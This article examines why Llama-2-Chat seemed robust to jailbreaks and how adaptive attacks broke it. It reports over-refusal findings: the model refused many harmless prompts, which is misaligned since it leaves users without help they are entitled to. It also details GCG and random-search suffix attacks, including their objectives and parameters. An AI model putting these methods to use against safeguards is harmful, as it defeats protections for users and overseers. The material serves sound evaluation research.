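# Llama-2-Chat's reported jailbreak robustness and its reversal by stronger attacks

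## Llama-2-Chat and how jailbreak attacks on it are measured

Llama-2-Chat is a family of conversational language models that Meta released in July 2023. Meta published the weights (the numbers that define a trained model), so anyone who accepted the licence could download the models and run them privately. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe three public sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but did not release it because they lacked time to red-team it (have people try to provoke harmful answers from it).

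Researchers who study attacks on language models adopted Llama-2-Chat early as a test target. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on the 7B chat model because it is small enough to attack quickly and Meta had tuned it extensively for safety. The Llama-2-Chat models gained a reputation for withstanding jailbreaks, inputs that make a safety-trained model carry out a request it would normally refuse. But in April 2024, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion obtained harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests from each of the three model sizes. The weights had not changed since July 2023, so the different results must come from the attacks and the way researchers measured them.

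### Safety training

Meta first trained the underlying Llama 2 models to predict text, using 2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It then turned them into chat models in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, it trained them on 27,540 example prompts with good answers. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models to predict the annotators' choices. One covered helpfulness and the other safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. Meta then trained the chat models further to produce answers that the reward models scored highly.

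The three sizes share much of this training. For part of the RLHF stage, Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt from the 70B model, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained all three models on it.

Every stage included safety work. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with the safe answers the model should give. The prompts covered a grid of risk categories (criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, unqualified advice) and question styles, including role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF, in which annotators picked the safest of several answers to a provocative prompt. To measure the effect of the safety data, Meta trained six variants of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples and increasing shares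 of a set of about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose with each increase, and the average helpfulness score stayed level.

In another technique, context distillation, Meta placed instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, which made the model answer more cautiously. It then trained the model to give those answers without the instructions. This tended to make replies vague on prompts the model already handled well, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

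More than 350 people red-teamed Llama-2-Chat, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation, and Meta fed their findings back into training. Meta tracked progress by counting how many prompts one person could write in an hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7B model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. In August 2023, Meta also submitted Llama 2 to a public exercise at the DEFCON hacker convention. Over 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies there, according to Meta's *AI safety policies for safety summit*.

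Meta's published safety evaluation used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 623 were multi-turn conversations. Three annotators rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it violated the guidelines. Llama-2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models, though Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favoured their own models. The red-teaming rate and the violation rate both measure resistance to prompts that people write in ordinary language, so they are weak evidence of how well the model resists a program that searches through meaningless strings of tokens.

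### The safety system prompt

Software inserts a user's message into a fixed format before passing it to a chat model. This format can begin with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever operates the model. Meta supplied a default one for Llama-2-Chat, called the safety system prompt here. The copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". It then has instructions to give safe and unbiased answers, leave out certain kinds of content, and explain why when a question makes no sense.

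With the safety system prompt in place, the model refused many harmless questions. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. The 70B chat model with the system prompt fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that used a violent word in an innocent context such as a video game, fully refusing 24 out of 25. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%. The remaining refusals must come from the training itself.

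Meta then stopped recommending the system prompt by default, citing community feedback about false refusals in a notice in the *Llama 2* code repository. It kept the prompt available as an example. Röttger and colleagues report that an early version of their paper was among the criticisms that led to the change. In the same file of updates, which the code platform OpenI mirrors, Meta told developers to keep running separate safety classifiers to catch unsafe output.

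Since then, papers have used the name "Llama-2-7B-Chat" for the model both with and without the safety system prompt, and the choice can change an attack's measured success. Geiping and colleagues kept the prompt because the refusals it encourages made the model a better target for their study, while Andriushchenko and colleagues kept it because it makes jailbreaking harder.

This kind of caution also affects how any low attack success rate should be interpreted. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defenses, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of the benign requests, while Vicuna, a more permissive open model, refused 9%.

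### What counts as a success

Andriushchenko and colleagues state the attacker's task as a search problem. Let R be a harmful request, LLM(P) the model's answer to a prompt P, and Judge a function that reads the answer and the request and returns yes or no. The attacker has to

find P such that Judge(LLM(P), R) = yes,

where P may be any sequence of tokens of any length. Chao and colleagues use the same definition. It does not require P to be readable or to resemble the request, so a paragraph of persuasion and a line of gibberish count equally.

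In practice, researchers let the attacker control only the user's message. Chao and colleagues do not let attackers change the system prompt or write the first words of the model's reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, also rules out prewritten replies, along with any retraining of the model.

The judge can be a person, a language model or a simple rule. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. An older rule searches the answer for particular strings of text. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with expert labels on 300 examples, string matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time and GPT-4 90.3% of the time. Most of string matching's errors were harmless answers counted as jailbreaks.

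The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as compliance. If an attack makes several fresh attempts at a request, known as restarts, one success is normally enough. The size of the test set limits how finely the rate can distinguish attacks. With the 50 requests that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, each request accounts for two percentage points. Some papers use the same term for a different quantity. Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each adversarial prompt and averaged how closely they matched a target text, so their ASR reflects how reliably a given prompt works rather than how many requests an attack succeeds on.

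### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the information they draw on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, distinguishes three levels:

- **White-box** attacks use the model's weights, and with them gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output.
- **Gray-box** attacks use limited signals, usually the log-probabilities ("logprobs") that the model assigns to possible next tokens.
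- **Black-box** attacks see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

Anyone can download Llama-2-Chat, so every attacker has white-box access to it in principle. Labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" therefore describe the information an attack uses, which may be less than the attacker has. Andriushchenko and colleagues list their access to Llama-2-Chat as full, but their random search, which tries random changes to a string and keeps those that help, reads only logprobs, so *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes it as gray-box. White-box attacks have the most information to work with, but the ranking of attacks on Llama-2-Chat depended more on how well each attack used its information than on how much it had.

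### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced the standard white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in the same month that Llama-2-Chat was released. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens it optimizes to make the model comply.

An optimizer needs a numerical score to improve, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict gives it very little guidance. GCG therefore uses the substitute goal of making the model begin its reply with a fixed affirmative string, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A language model chooses each token based on all the preceding text, so a reply that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix could otherwise get the model to say "Sure"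 by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

The loss, the number that the algorithm tries to lower, is the negative log-probability of that target string. For an input x, which includes the request and the suffix, and a target of H tokens t₁ to t_H,

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)].

If the target has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, after the first, a probability of 0.1, the whole string has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of about 3.0 in natural logarithms. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to begin its response with the target.

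Lowering the loss is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can nudge the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but one token can only replace another outright. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. GCG uses gradients to decide which ones deserve a test. Starting from a placeholder suffix, it repeats these steps:

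1. **Estimate.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each suffix position. One backward pass through the model gives a rough forecast, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. **Shortlist.** At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising forecasts (the "top-k"). Twenty positions give 5,120 candidate swaps.
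3. **Sample.** It draws 512 candidates at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
4. **Test.** It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes the exact loss for each. The forecasts assume that the loss changes along a straight line, which is a poor description of exchanging a whole token, so this check is essential.
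5. **Keep the best.** The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. In the published algorithm this happens even if the old suffix had a lower loss than all 512.

The closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, chooses one position before each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues found that drawing candidates from all positions made a surprisingly large difference with the same number of tests.

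By default, the loop runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, so one request takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 candidate evaluations, plus 500 gradient computations. Chao and colleagues also report 256,000 queries per request for default GCG, along with 17 million tokens. A full run over their 100 requests takes 25.6 million queries. These defaults are a convention, and other researchers have used more steps. Geiping and colleagues kept the batch of 512 but ran between 500 and 3,000 steps depending on the difficulty of the problem, for a maximum of about 1.5 million evaluations.

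Zou and colleagues also describe a version that searches for a single suffix to work on many requests. Each request has its own target string and loss. The algorithm scales the gradients so that no request dominates, adds them up to build the shortlist, and picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far, which gave better results than optimizing for all requests from the start. In the main experiment, they optimized a suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

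When GCG optimizes one suffix for 25 requests, each step can need 25 times as many loss computations as in the single-request version, but the finished suffix needs only one query per new request. The suffix can also be tried on other models, which is called transfer. Papers report success rates for both versions as "GCG", although the single-request rate measures how often a separate search succeeds and the many-request rate measures how widely one suffix works.

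### What a failed search shows

Unless the judge errs, one successful jailbreak proves that a working prompt exists for that request. A failed search does not prove that none exists, because the definition of a jailbreak covers every possible prompt and any search tests only a tiny fraction of them. Default GCG, for example, tests at most 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens that Llama 2's vocabulary allows. An ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of requests for which a successful prompt exists. A claim of robustness needs an upper bound, which a failed search cannot provide.

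Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made this point in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama-2-Chat. They had run ARCA and GBDA, two of the best text attacks of the time, against Vicuna, and both failed almost every time. The team could not tell from these failures whether the model was robust or the attacks were too weak, so they built tests that were known to have a solution. Using GPT-2, a small older model with no safety training, they tried up to a million token sequences in front of a piece of text and recorded which rare next words the model could produce. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but certain preceding text makes it close a bracket instead. In each test, an attack had to produce a rare continuation that this brute-force search had already shown to be possible.

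ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached only 30.6%. The attacks usually missed solutions that existed, so their failures on Vicuna are weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. The experiment does not show that Vicuna could be jailbroken, since it used a different model, GPT-2, and harmless target words. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might succeed against aligned models, and GCG followed within weeks.

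There is also a theoretical reason to expect such prompts. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wolf and others that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability, even if the model was trained with RLHF. The proof shows that such a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it.

GCG's failures against Llama-2-7B-Chat also don't show that the model is robust. Chao and colleagues recorded an ASR of 3% for default GCG on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, but the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 90% on the same requests with the same judge.

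## Benchmark results that made Llama-2-Chat look robust

Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in the paper that introduced GCG, and they succeeded on most of their requests. The low success rates, such as JailbreakBench's 3% for GCG, came later from benchmarks that ran many attacks on many models under one set of rules.

### GCG's first results

Zou and colleagues wrote a test set, AdvBench, for their experiments. It has 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings, which average 16 tokens. An attack succeeds on a request if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, and on a string if the model outputs it exactly.

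Zou and colleagues optimized a separate GCG suffix for each of 100 requests, and also ran the shared-suffix version of GCG. For comparison, they ran three older attacks, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, with the same suffix length and number of steps. PEZ and GBDA optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens and then convert them into real tokens. The researchers ran each of these two attacks from 16 random starting points and kept the best result.

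Success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Attack | Separate suffixes, 100 requests | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 new requests | Exact strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG, the first strong optimizer, broke Llama-2-Chat on most requests in the month the model was released, so it is only partly true that the model resisted GCG. It was more resistant than Vicuna-7B, on which GCG succeeded 99% of the time with a separate suffix for each request and 98% of the time on new requests with one shared suffix.

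The choice of attack also mattered much more on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on Vicuna. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG, with 95% for separate suffixes and the same 98% on new requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt's shared suffix reached 35%, while GCG's reached 84%. PEZ and GBDA reached at most 1%, so testing only those two could have made the model look almost unbreakable.

GCG's shared suffix did better than the suffixes it tailored to single requests, and Zou and colleagues do not explain why. If one suffix works on 84 of 100 new requests, many of the 44 failed single-request searches probably missed a suffix that would have worked. This is only an inference, since the two sets of 100 requests may differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues later used a similar effect, starting hard searches from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

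### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. They built a benchmark to compare attacks under common rules and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. Every model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They fixed the length of answers at 512 tokens because they had found that length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older string-matching judges.

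The text part of HarmBench has 400 requests:

- **Standard** (200): self-contained instructions like those in AdvBench.
- **Contextual** (100): instructions that refer to an accompanying text, such as a profile of the person whom a misleading email should target.
- **Copyright** (100): requests for long passages of books or for song lyrics.

Mazeika and colleagues judged answers to the standard and contextual requests with a Llama-2-13B-Chat model that they retrained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set. An answer counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the result contains errors, so that the test measures willingness rather than skill. For copyright requests, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

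The attacks cover several approaches. "Human jailbreaks" are prompt templates that people had shared online. AutoDAN starts from hand-written prompts of this kind and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the most promising ones. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model rewrites the request again and again in response to the target's answers. TAP does the same but explores a branching tree of rewrites. The success rates over all 400 requests were:

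| Attack | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 70B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 24.3% |
| Human jailbreaks | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 39.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 66.0% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 51.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3% | 16.3% | 20.5% | 56.3% |
| GCG, shared suffix | 21.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 61.5% |
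| GCG, separate suffixes | 32.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% | 65.5% |

These results are the best evidence for Llama-2-Chat's reputation for robustness. Hand-written templates worked no better on the 7B model than asking directly. AutoDAN was the most successful attack on Vicuna 7B but the least successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, attacks succeeded less often against the 7B and 13B chat models than against any other open model in the study. GCG still succeeded on about a third of requests at every model size.

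Two features of the design lower some of these rates. Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR as the share of test prompts that work, so the rate for human jailbreaks is an average over templates. An attacker who tried several templates on each request would succeed on more requests. The researchers also replaced the commercial models that some attacks normally use with Mixtral, an open model, to save money. They acknowledge that this can weaken those attacks.

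GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat also varied greatly with the type of request:

| Request type | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| Contextual | 58.0% | 80.0% |
| Copyright | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The copyright requests make up a quarter of the total, and almost no attack succeeded on them with any model of this size. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that small models cannot reproduce the texts. Llama-2-7B-Chat's 3% rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence about its safety training, and Vicuna's rate was even lower. Without the copyright requests, GCG's success rate would be about 42% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 87% on Vicuna 7B.

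On contextual requests, GCG succeeded more than half the time against the 7B model and 68% of the time against the 70B. PAIR and TAP also did much better on these than on standard requests, succeeding 19% and 25% of the time against the 7B. Refusing arguably matters most for contextual requests, because a search engine is little help with them. One of the researchers picked 20 at random, spent ten minutes searching for an answer to each, and found none. The same exercise turned up answers to half of a sample of requests from AdvBench.

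Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within a model family, but large differences in robustness between families. They concluded that training data and methods affect robustness far more than the number of parameters does. The Llama-2-Chat results fit this view, since the three sizes share much of their safety training and had similar scores.

HarmBench treated adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, as vital for testing filters and other software placed around a model. For the model itself, it suggested that "a pre-existing battery of attacks" would make robustness easier to establish. Llama-2-Chat is a counterexample, because the strongest attack in HarmBench's battery had a 37.5% success rate on the 70B model, and two months later Andriushchenko and colleagues published an adaptive attack that reached 100% on the same weights. The two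 teams used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the battery clearly missed a serious weakness.

### Other tests with fixed attacks

Other comparisons also put Llama-2-Chat near the top. In *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024), no attack strategy reached a 24% success rate on the 7B or 13B model. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers eight models, several much newer than Llama-2-Chat. When requests were placed in jailbreak templates, 86.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were safe, the highest share of the eight, compared with 75.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 2025, and 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

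Such averages can make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. *S-Eval* (2024), a safety test suite, includes ten fixed jailbreak attacks, which succeeded on average 34.4% of the time on the 13B chat model and 21.8% on the 70B. When a request counts as broken if any of the ten attacks works on it, the rates rise to 97.0% and 87.3%. *S-Eval* calls this an "adaptive attack", but it uses the same ten attacks on every model and does not tailor them to Llama-2-Chat. The paper still concludes that the LLaMA family's safety training resists jailbreaks better than that of other models. This can be true despite the high rates, because it only compares models with each other.

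Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight older attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Their strictest judge on average was a keyword-free classifier from earlier work, but the more informative one is a language model that scores whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. Under this judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat again did well against most attacks:

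| Attack | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0% | 64% |
| PAIR | 8% | 34% |
| GCG (250 steps) | 18% | 34% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 22% | 100% |
| DeepInception | 30% | 32% |

DeepInception is a fixed science-fiction template that asks for a story within a story. With only one answer per request, it worked nearly as often on Llama-2-7B-Chat as on Vicuna. However, this result depended on the judge, and the classifier counted no successes on either model.

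Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama-2-7B-Chat the 50 plain requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each, with the usual randomness in word choice. One answer per request had produced no successes. With 100 answers, the language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be mistakes, because judging 100 answers per request gives the judge many more chances to err. But the result suggests that benchmarks that take one greedy answer per prompt, as HarmBench does, may make a model look more robust than it is.

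### How papers described the model

Mazeika and colleagues called the Llama-2-Chat models "a strong baseline defense" for attack research to improve against. They wrote that these were "the most robust models to GCG" before their own R2D2, which they trained specifically against that attack. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) described LLaMA as a "noteworthy challenge" compared with Vicuna.

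The numbers support these relative statements, but other descriptions went further. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that safety training had made the Llama models "resilient to jailbreaks, even in white-box scenarios", citing Zou and colleagues as evidence. Zou and colleagues, however, reported success rates of 56% to 88% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and described the 56% as success on "a vast majority of instances".

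Andriushchenko and colleagues listed the best earlier success rates as 92% for the 7B model, 30% for the 13B and 38% for the 70B. The 30% and 38% match GCG's results in HarmBench, which used a different set of requests. Somebody had therefore already broken the 7B model on nearly every request before the adaptive attack appeared. People believed the two larger models were robust on the basis of far fewer attempts.

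Llama-2-Chat kept its reputation for robustness after stronger attacks succeeded against it. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) still describes Llama-2-7B-Chat as "widely considered a strong baseline defense" that often shows high robustness to gradient-based attacks.

### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench gives the clearest comparison between the attacks that made Llama-2-Chat look robust and the one that jailbroke it. Chao and colleagues compiled 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories of misuse. They took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and its predecessor, and wrote the other 55 themselves. Because some older test sets contain duplicates and impossible tasks, they tried to make each request distinct and possible to fulfil in text.

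Each model generates 150 tokens with greedy decoding, and Llama-2-7B-Chat uses its safety system prompt. The judge is Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 90.7% of examples, about as often as GPT-4. Chao and colleagues preferred it to GPT-4 because its weights are public and will not change. They do not let attackers use this judge while developing an attack, so that attackers cannot optimize prompts to fool it.

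The evaluation used four attacks. PAIR and GCG ran with their default settings. AIM was the most popular template on the website Jailbreak Chat. "Prompt with random search", an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines a hand-written template with an optimized suffix.

| Attack | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average queries on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% | 69% | 71% | 34% | 88 |
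| AIM template | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | not counted |
| GCG | 3% | 80% | 47% | 4% | 256,000 |
| Prompt with random search | 90% | 89% | 93% | 78% | 25 |

Under the first three attacks, Llama-2-7B-Chat looks like the most robust of the four models. Under the "prompt with random search" attack, it does slightly worse than Vicuna, which earlier tests had used as the example of a weak model. The small number of queries is misleading because it leaves out the work of writing the template and finding a good starting suffix.

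The two attacks in this table were tested with the same model, system prompt, requests, answer length and judge, so none of these can explain why GCG reached 3% and prompt with random search reached 90%. Chance cannot explain the gap either. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 8% for GCG and about 83% to 94% for prompt with random search.

The gap also appears in every part of the test set:

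| Source of requests | GCG | Prompt with random search |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (18) | 6% | 100% |
| HarmBench and predecessor (27) | 4% | 93% |
| New (55) | 2% | 85% |

GCG succeeded on three requests, one from each source. Chao and colleagues attribute its lower score than in earlier papers mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. That may help explain why GCG's score fell from the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported, but prompt with random search was tested on the same requests with the same judge.

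The judge's overall false positive rate was 11.6%, far too low to produce the random-search attack's 90 successes from harmless answers. Chao and colleagues had checked the judge on examples that included 50 prompts from this attack, 20 of them written for Llama-2. The attack's three creators also worked on JailbreakBench, which is a possible conflict of interest. But so did the creators of PAIR, which scored 0%, and the benchmark's prompts and answers are public.

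The comparison does not show which part of the winning attack explains its higher success rate, because the attack used a new template, a different search method and a prepared starting point, while GCG and PAIR ran as published. AIM's 0% is weak evidence about hand-written templates in general because it comes from a single prompt. The benchmark's leaderboard dates that prompt to March 2023, four months before Meta released the model, so Meta may have trained against it or similar prompts.

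### Refusing harmless requests

Llama-2-7B-Chat refused most of JailbreakBench's benign requests. The low attack success rates may therefore reflect the model's tendency to refuse most requests on sensitive topics rather than an ability to recognize attacks.

However, the benign requests are hard cases. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues admit that a cautious company might want its model to refuse some of the benign requests, and they describe the test as a quick check, not a full measure of usefulness. But Röttger and colleagues also found that Llama-2 refused safe requests when they used different prompts, and noted that it mostly identified the context as safe but refused anyway.

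A model can block some attacks without being as cautious as Llama-2-Chat. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of safe prompts, compared with 38% for Llama-2-70B-Chat with the safety system prompt. Yet in JailbreakBench, the AIM template had a 0% success rate against a later version of GPT-4, and GCG suffixes copied from Vicuna had a 4% success rate. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 0% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2's extra caution may have helped most against attacks like PAIR, although the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

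Llama-2-Chat's low attack success rates are less impressive because some of its apparent robustness came from over-refusal, which also withheld useful answers. Over-refusal did not protect the model from the attack that combines a prompt with random search.

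## The adaptive attack, one component at a time

The attack that reached 90% on JailbreakBench has three components. A prompt template surrounds the request, a random search adjusts a suffix, and self-transfer starts that search from a suffix that already worked on an easier request. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added these components in turn on the 7B model, the success rate rose from 0% to about 50% and then to 100%. This experiment is the most direct evidence of which components matter, although it did not test several combinations.

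The 50 requests come from AdvBench and were chosen for the PAIR paper to be distinct from each other and to cover varied kinds of harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues left the safety system prompt in place and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10.

The researchers call the attack "adaptive" because they chose the method separately for each model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone was enough. Random search needs log-probabilities, which are not available for Anthropic's Claude models, so for most of those models the researchers wrote the first words of the reply themselves. For Llama-2-Chat, they describe the key element as self-transfer, which means starting the search from a suffix found by attacking the same model. Only this suffix was specific to Llama-2-Chat, since the template and search procedure were standard ones also used on other models.

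### The template

The template is a fixed text with a set of rules, a slot for the harmful request and a slot for the suffix. It is designed to make the model begin its reply with a given affirmative string and to steer it away from its usual refusal. The researchers tuned the rules one by one for the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then used the same text for every request.

Without search, the template succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% to GPT-4 Turbo and 20% to Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. It failed on every request to all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. A benchmark that used this template as a fixed jailbreak would have given Llama-2-Chat a perfect robustness score.

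The template may have affected the model even with a 0% success rate, because the rate counts only finished jailbreaks. If the template raised the probability of an affirmative first word from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand, for example, the model would still refuse almost every time, but a search would need to raise that probability by a much smaller factor. The template could also help after the first word, because it specifies how the rest of the answer should go.

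### Random search

Random search is an old and very simple optimizer, which Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to a 1963 work by Rastrigin. They chose it partly because it had worked well in attacks on image classifiers. Let T(R, s) be the template with request R and suffix s inserted. The search tries to raise the score

f(s) = log p("Sure" | T(R, s)),

which is the log-probability that the first token of the reply is "Sure". It works as follows:

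1. Start with a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and read the log-probability of the target token.
4. Keep the change if the score went up. Otherwise go back to the previous suffix.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 10,000 iterations.

The researchers sometimes also allowed a few restarts. They took the idea of using a suffix, and of aiming for "Sure", from GCG.

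Unlike GCG, the search uses no gradients, so it needs less memory and works on models that return only log-probabilities. It never accepts a candidate that lowers the score, whereas GCG can. It also tests one candidate per iteration instead of 512, so its limit of 10,000 iterations allows about 4% of the 256,000 candidates that default GCG evaluates.

Random search can compete with gradient-based search even though it has no information about which of the about 800,000 possible single-token swaps in a 25-token suffix are promising. GCG's gradients only roughly predict what a swap will do, and other experiments suggest that they help fairly little. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared a plain gradient-free local search with GCG on Llama 2, using 20-token suffixes and the same amount of computation for both. The local search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points)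 and GCG on 45% (±5). Changing how the gradient-free attack chose among the suffixes it had already visited, and using what the paper calls a few-shot strategy, raised its success rate to 80%.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) found something similar on Llama-2-7B-Chat with an improved version of GCG. After 1,000 steps, the improved version made the model produce the exact target string for 94% of requests. With candidates drawn at random instead of chosen using gradients, the rate was still 78%, compared with 56% for the original GCG with gradients. This shows that a search without gradients can do well on this model, but not that random candidates are better than gradients, because the improved version also had a better-chosen target string and several other changes. Random search therefore probably did not beat GCG by being a better optimizer.

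### Why aim only at the first token

GCG tries to raise the probability of a whole opening sentence, while random search in this attack targets only one token. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain why the narrower goal may be easier to optimize. They tracked GCG's loss separately for the first, second, fourth and eighth tokens of the target and found that the first token was the main obstacle.

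GCG's loss scores each later token as if the model had already produced the ones before it. Even a model that tends to refuse is likely to follow "Sure, here" with "is", so whether it refuses or complies depends almost entirely on the first token.

The GCG loss gives every token equal weight. Suppose one change to the suffix lowers the loss on the first token by 0.2 and raises the combined loss on the other tokens by 0.3. GCG will rate this change as harmful, even though it made progress on the first token, the only difficult part. Optimizing only the first token's loss avoids this noise.

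The disadvantage is that a model can say "Sure" and then fail to give a harmful answer. Sitawarin and colleagues saw this with PAL, an attack in which a second, open model guides the search. Under PAL, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the exact target string more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did (38% against 18% of requests), but it produced harmful content less often (48% against 84%, as judged by two of the researchers). In some failures the model agreed to help and then wrote about an unrelated subject that the suffix had suggested.

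Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, observed another version of the problem when they ran the attack on Gemma-7B. The search quickly made the target token probable, but the model often refused right after producing it. They saw this only when Gemma had a safety system prompt.

The first-token objective targets only the start of the response, so this attack relies on the template to keep the model answering after that. This is one reason to doubt that the template and the search make separate contributions that can be added up.

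### Self-transfer

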